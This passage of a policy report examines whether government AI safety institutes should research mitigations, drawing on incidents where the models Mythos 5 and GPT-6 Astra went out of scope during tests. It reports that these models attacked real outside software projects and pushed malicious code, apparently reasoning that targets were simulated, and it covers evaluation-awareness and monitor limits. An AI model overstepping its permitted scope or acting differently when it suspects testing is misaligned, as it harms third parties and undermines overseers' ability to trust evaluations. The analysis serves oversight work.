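One-sided errors alone would not prove this, because a model trained mostly in simulations might assume that everything is a simulation and would also make one-sided errors. The model's answers to direct questions are harder to explain this way, since they show that it could reach the right conclusion when it was not about to act.

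Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation. This advice is relevant to GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside software projects. After October, officials should be less reassured by the possibility that Astra thought the targets were fake.

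The wording of an agency's rules also matters. Astra almost entirely stopped attacking outside projects when its instructions more explicitly prohibited using the internet, whereas Mythos 5 kept attacking despite information that its target was a real person. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is weak evidence, but an explicit prohibition may work better than a fact from which the model must infer that it should stop.

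#### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the worst transcript in detail, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had gone out of scope. Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the worst transcript to see how often it would launch the attack. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 did so in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore not a rare outcome from that point, but the replays do not measure how often a new run would reach it.

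Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. People outside the company can't easily check this. A flag also may not be enough, because people read very few of the transcripts flagged by the monitor on Anthropic's internal platform. A flag would stop such an attack only if the monitor can block actions itself or send an urgent alert to somebody who can.

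#### What each could see

AISI had built the test, so it could reproduce it faithfully, run it on other companies' models, and show that the problem was not confined to Anthropic. AISI could also report its own mistakes in setting up the test, which a developer would have had to learn about from AISI.

In September, Anthropic had analysed four other incidents in which its models reached the live internet during tests, after a partner's configuration error. For that analysis, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, about 230 times as many as AISI scanned. The review found no further cases as severe as the four. Claude belongs to the same family as the models under review and might share their blind spots, but no agency could have attempted a search of that size without Anthropic's records.

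The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models more often detected that they were being evaluated. Customers should also see the improvement if it came from training, but they may not if it came from the models detecting the evaluation.

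### What AISI learned about Anthropic

The October investigation gives some support to the idea that an agency understands developers better if it does research itself. A developer could have dismissed the incident as a model playing along with what it took for a game. AISI's researchers tested that explanation and showed it was inadequate. Two of the six researchers, Xander Davies and Robert Kirk, had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so AISI already had people who had helped develop a mitigation when it needed to investigate a failure.

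But the support is limited. The investigation required skill in testing models, and a team that had never built a safeguard might have done it equally well. Anthropic had already named biased reasoning as a recurring problem in its September analysis of the other incidents, so AISI partly confirmed what the developer already knew. An outside laboratory with the same access might have reached the same result. Above all, AISI learned about a model's behaviour but not about the company's choices. Its experiments don't show whether anyone at Anthropic noticed this tendency before giving Mythos 5 to customers, or which remedies the company considered.

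AISI may have learned more about what developers face from the incident itself. Like them, it had to decide how much freedom to give an agent whose abilities were growing, and it relied for too long on a judgement that had suited weaker models. On 12 October, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. Staff who have had to shut down their own agents should be better able to tell whether a developer's plan for doing so is realistic, although they gained this experience by running AI systems rather than by researching mitigations.

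The investigation also lets AISI ask Anthropic better questions, such as how much of Mythos 5's training took place in simulated networks, whether that training ever rewarded the model for treating an outside target as fake, and what the company changed in later models.

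## The trade-offs of government mitigation research and how it goes wrong

### Fewer people for testing and tracking

While AISI's researchers were investigating Mythos 5, they had less time to test newer models. Every research project takes time away from other work, and the loss is large in AI safety because few people can do the research. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website, points out that public institutes have to compete with well-funded companies for these researchers.

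Suppose an agency has 12 specialists who each work 45 weeks a year, and a thorough test of a new model takes 15 weeks of specialist time. They can test 36 models a year. If four of them spend the year building a monitor, the other eight can test only 24. If developers release 30 important models that year, the agency has to skip six or test all 30 less carefully.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined an OpenAI plan that would give CAISI several new jobs, including evaluating models, setting standards and certifying private assessors. She warned that these jobs compete for the same scarce experts, and that new agencies often disappoint when they build several unfamiliar capabilities at once. Mitigation research would be another capability for CAISI to build.

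Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could legally release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan pointed out that this check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. If CAISI moved too many specialists to research, the public could end up using a model that the government hadn't finished testing.

Outsiders can look for an agency that publishes more and more papers on mitigations while its tests of new models are late or incomplete. This is only a reason to ask questions. For example, AISI ran out of time to finish its monitoring tests on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI controlled how much time AISI had. Outsiders could judge more easily if agencies published the share of planned tests they completed before each release. Neglected tracking is harder to notice, because nobody outside the agency knows when a record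 is a year out of date.

One remedy is to let the testing team call researchers back before a major release. But a 12-week study that loses three weeks to each of two releases takes at least 18 weeks, and the model under study may be obsolete by then. Researchers may also leave if they keep having to drop their projects.

### Whether to leave solutions to developers

An agency could avoid this drawback by measuring how well mitigations work and leaving developers to improve them. Developers have the newest models, data from real use and far more money. They also have a reason to fix flaws that embarrass them.

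AISI's finding that safeguards depend mostly on developers' effort and money supports this view. If it is right, publishing a comparison that shames the company with the weakest safeguards might improve safeguards more than developing a new technique.

The usual reply is that companies invest too little in mitigations that mainly benefit other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £10 million and prevents £50 million of expected harm. If only £4 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, the developer loses £6 million by adding the safeguard, although society as a whole gains £40 million. Companies have even less reason to fund research into new safeguards, because competitors can copy a published method without paying for it.

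This reply is stronger for some mitigations than for others. A company that publishes its model's weights gains little from protecting copies that other people run, but a company that sells access to a hosted model suffers some of the embarrassment when its filter fails. Governments could also correct underinvestment by requiring the safeguard or making the developer liable for the full £50 million. But Khan notes that liability cannot undo a catastrophe, and no law can usefully require a method that nobody has invented.

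The case for government research is therefore strongest when no adequate method exists and the benefits would go mostly to people outside the company doing the work. Safeguards for open-weight models meet both conditions. Alignment also lacks an adequate method, but companies already have a commercial reason to work on much of it, because they want models that follow instructions.

### Judging one's own work

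The AI Security Institute says part of its job is to "develop and test risk mitigations". A team that has spent a year on a filter will want it to succeed, and may test it with the attacks it was designed to stop. The agency might also be too lenient with developers who adopt its filter and too strict with those who prefer an unfamiliar alternative.

Red-teaming creates a milder version of the same conflict. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. When his team tests the next version, it is partly testing its own advice. The conflict could grow now that AISI is also drafting standards. If a standard recommended a method that AISI had invented, a bad result for that method would embarrass both its inventors and the standard's writers.

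AISI has been frank about its own field so far. For example, it published the disappointing result on protein models even though it had helped develop training-data filtering. But admitting that a field has problems is easier than giving a poor rating to a company that followed your advice.

To check for bias, an agency could ask an outside laboratory to attack its monitor and a comparable one without saying which is the agency's. If the agency rated its own monitor much higher than the laboratory did, it was probably too lenient.

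The standard remedy is to put research and assessment in separate teams with separate managers. But the main argument for in-house research is that people who have built safeguards judge them better, and the agency wastes that experience if the builders never take part in assessments.

A narrower rule that only barred researchers from assessing products that use methods they developed would keep more of the benefit. They could still explain those methods to the assessors and work on other cases. Under this rule, the two researchers who worked on *Deep Ignorance* could still have investigated Mythos 5, because the investigation was not about filtering training data.

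In an agency with ten specialists, even the narrow rule might leave nobody qualified to do the assessment. The agency could then ask another country's institute to do it. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and allowed for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The developer might have to consent before the second institute could see confidential material, and getting that consent would take time.

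### Dependence on developers

AISI relies on developers for early access to models, does research with some of them, accepts their money for its grants and hires their former staff. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes the government's work on AI risks as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. An official who will soon need access to a company's next model has a reason to soften a harsh finding about that company, even if nobody there asks.

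#### Money and staff

Companies' contributions are growing. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called support from OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October 2026 the government committed £100 million to a laboratory for AI biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to models rather than cash. If they provide the full amount, two-thirds of the laboratory's resources will come from them, in a form that is probably useful only for work with their own models. The laboratory could not easily replace that support if it fell out with them.

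A staff move has already caused a public conflict of interest. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder that contributes to the Alignment Project, and resigned in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safeguards had lasted five days and that MPs wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict.

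In the US, an official's past work for an AI company seems to have counted against him. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

#### Whether dependence has softened findings

None of these cases shows that an agency toned down a finding. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and publicly accused Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning" even though AISI works closely with Anthropic. But outsiders see only what AISI publishes, so they cannot tell whether it left anything out.

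One sequence of events could make officials more cautious about writing critical reports, even if Anthropic didn't intend it to. On 4 August 2026 AISI published its report on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had behaved worst. Four weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic probably wasn't punishing AISI, because it withheld the model from every organisation outside the US.

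Cooperation with companies could do harm even if all findings are reported honestly. Araujo and colleagues describe a concern that voluntary arrangements with companies may make governments less interested in effective regulation. A minister who can point to a good working relationship may feel less need to pass a law.

#### Remedies

An outsider can check whether an agency treats companies that fund it differently from those that don't, and whether it takes longer to publish bad news about them. Khan recommends that agencies publish their methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over the text. Without such rules, she argues, an agency may lend the government's credibility to what the industry wanted anyway. She also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and "cooling-off" periods when people change jobs.

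These rules have drawbacks. Khan thinks movement between companies and government is "close to unavoidable", because people who have worked at frontier developers have expertise that barely exists elsewhere. If a recruit has to wait a year before assessing her former employer, much of what she knows about its practices will be out of date. If the Alignment Project had refused OpenAI's money, it would have had funding for about 12 fewer grants of average size.

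The agency could also publish a list of the changes that a developer requested to each report, and whether it accepted them. This would take almost no work, although some developers might respond by sharing less information.

### False reassurance

AISI does not approve models, but people may take its involvement as a sign that a model is safe. When the Cabinet Office responded to public concern about AI in September 2026, the statement LBC published cited AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra but gave no results. AISI's later announcement about Astra's supply-chain attacks showed that testing alone was no reason to feel safer.

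Governments also have reasons to present results favourably. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, and admitted in the same sentence that every system was still vulnerable. Mitigation research could make this worse, because a company could advertise a filter as "developed with government scientists" long after attackers had learned to get past it.

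Official confidence is harder to interpret when the same person promotes AI and assesses it. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, to help "unlock the benefits" of the technology, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This gave AISI a direct route to the prime minister, but it also gave one of its leaders a stake in the success of AI policy. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These roles seem more compatible.

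Readers should be suspicious whenever a minister or company mentions a government test without its result. An agency can help by writing one sentence for others to use that states what it tested, what it found and what it did not finish. For Astra, AISI could have written that the model sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulations and that AISI had not completed its monitoring tests. Ministers would lose a convenient talking point, and such frankness might alarm people. The agency would sometimes have to leave out a result until the developer had fixed the flaw.

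### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing AISI's automated method for generating jailbreaks in full would help developers strengthen their filters, but it would also help criminals get past them. When New York Times journalists watched AISI's red team extract instructions for making anthrax, the newspaper agreed not to name the model. Such secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents readers from checking whether the developer fixed the problem.

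Governments can also keep information secret when publishing it would not help an attacker. Transformer reported that in 2026 the US Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with three companies from its website without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. A related group, NIST's AI Safety Consortium, grew to about 280 member organisations, but NIST never published records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Publishing the goals, at least, seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

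An agency could do what computer security researchers often do, and give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it. The agency would then publish the type of attack, how often it worked and how long it took to develop, but not the prompts. It could give the full record to another country's institute, which would try to repeat the result.

During those 90 days, other developers whose models have the same flaw would not know about it. Sharing the full record would also require secure channels between institutes, because details of a model's abilities can be commercially sensitive and affect national security. The approach is less useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies already in use. For those, the agency has to decide whether disclosing the flaw would help defenders more than attackers.

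### Safety methods that make models more capable

Some mitigations also make AI systems more useful, and therefore more powerful. The best-known example is training models on human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. One of its inventors, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at CAISI.

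A government could have a similar effect by accident. Suppose its researchers invent a monitor that halves rule violations per task. If the monitor gives a company enough confidence to run four times as many tasks, total violations double. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on how serious the violations are and what the extra tasks achieve, but the agency should at least know that total violations might rise.

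Before publishing a method, the agency could test whether it improves a model's general abilities as well as its safety. After publication, the agency could watch for companies using the method in products where safety is not a concern. The extra tests would delay the publication of methods that people need. Rejecting every method that improves general abilities would also be a mistake, because companies are most willing to adopt safety measures that make their products better.

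### Duplicating company work

When the British government announced AISI in 2023, critics argued that it might duplicate work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. AISI's testing has largely answered that criticism. In July 2026, Transformer reported that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found.

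Despite this success, mitigation research can duplicate companies' work. A team can find a new flaw in a company's filter and then spend a year developing a fix that the company already tried and abandoned. If engineers at several developers recognise the agency's method as one they already use, the agency has probably wasted its time.

Some repetition is useful. Araujo and colleagues point out that overlapping institutions can provide additional lines of defence, and a government team that deliberately repeats a company's experiment may catch an error. Repeating work unknowingly is wasteful. Before starting a project, an agency can reduce this waste by asking developers what they have already tried. A company might describe a project it finds awkward as redundant to discourage it, but asking two competitors separately would make such deception harder.

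### Political vulnerability

When Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, AISI, in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team on criminal misuse. In the same press release, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. AISI still began to expand its work on mitigations a month later.

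The US has renamed its centre twice, and in 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium, but one of the consortium's six new task groups still studies bias and the limitations of generative AI. Names are therefore a poor guide to what an agency does, and an outsider would learn more from its budget, its publications and how long its leaders stay.

CAISI is in trouble by those measures. It has stopped publishing, and it lost Burns' replacement as director after a few months. Critics of its informal reporting to the White House told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

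Mitigation research is more vulnerable to such changes than testing, because it takes longer. A test can produce a result within weeks, but a three-year project may produce nothing usable if a new government cancels it halfway through.

Congress could protect CAISI by writing its role into law. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still choose a weak director, and a list of duties written in 2026 might be out of date by 2028. Researchers can also protect their work by publishing code and partial results as they go, so others can continue it if the project ends. But if they choose only projects that divide into short stages, they will tend to avoid the hardest problems.

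### When to track, fund or do the research

- An agency should only track mitigation research if it has no staff who could run an experiment, or if it already struggles to finish its tests of new models. Tracking may also be enough when another country's institute is studying the problem and shares what it finds.
- It should fund research if too few people are working on a problem, companies have little reason to solve it, and researchers can publish the results safely. It also needs at least two or three specialists of its own to choose the projects and follow them.
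- It should do the research itself if the work depends on secret information, or if its staff will have to judge developers' decisions about the same kind of mitigation. It should also be able to keep up its testing, find someone else to assess what it builds, and publish its failures without a developer's permission.
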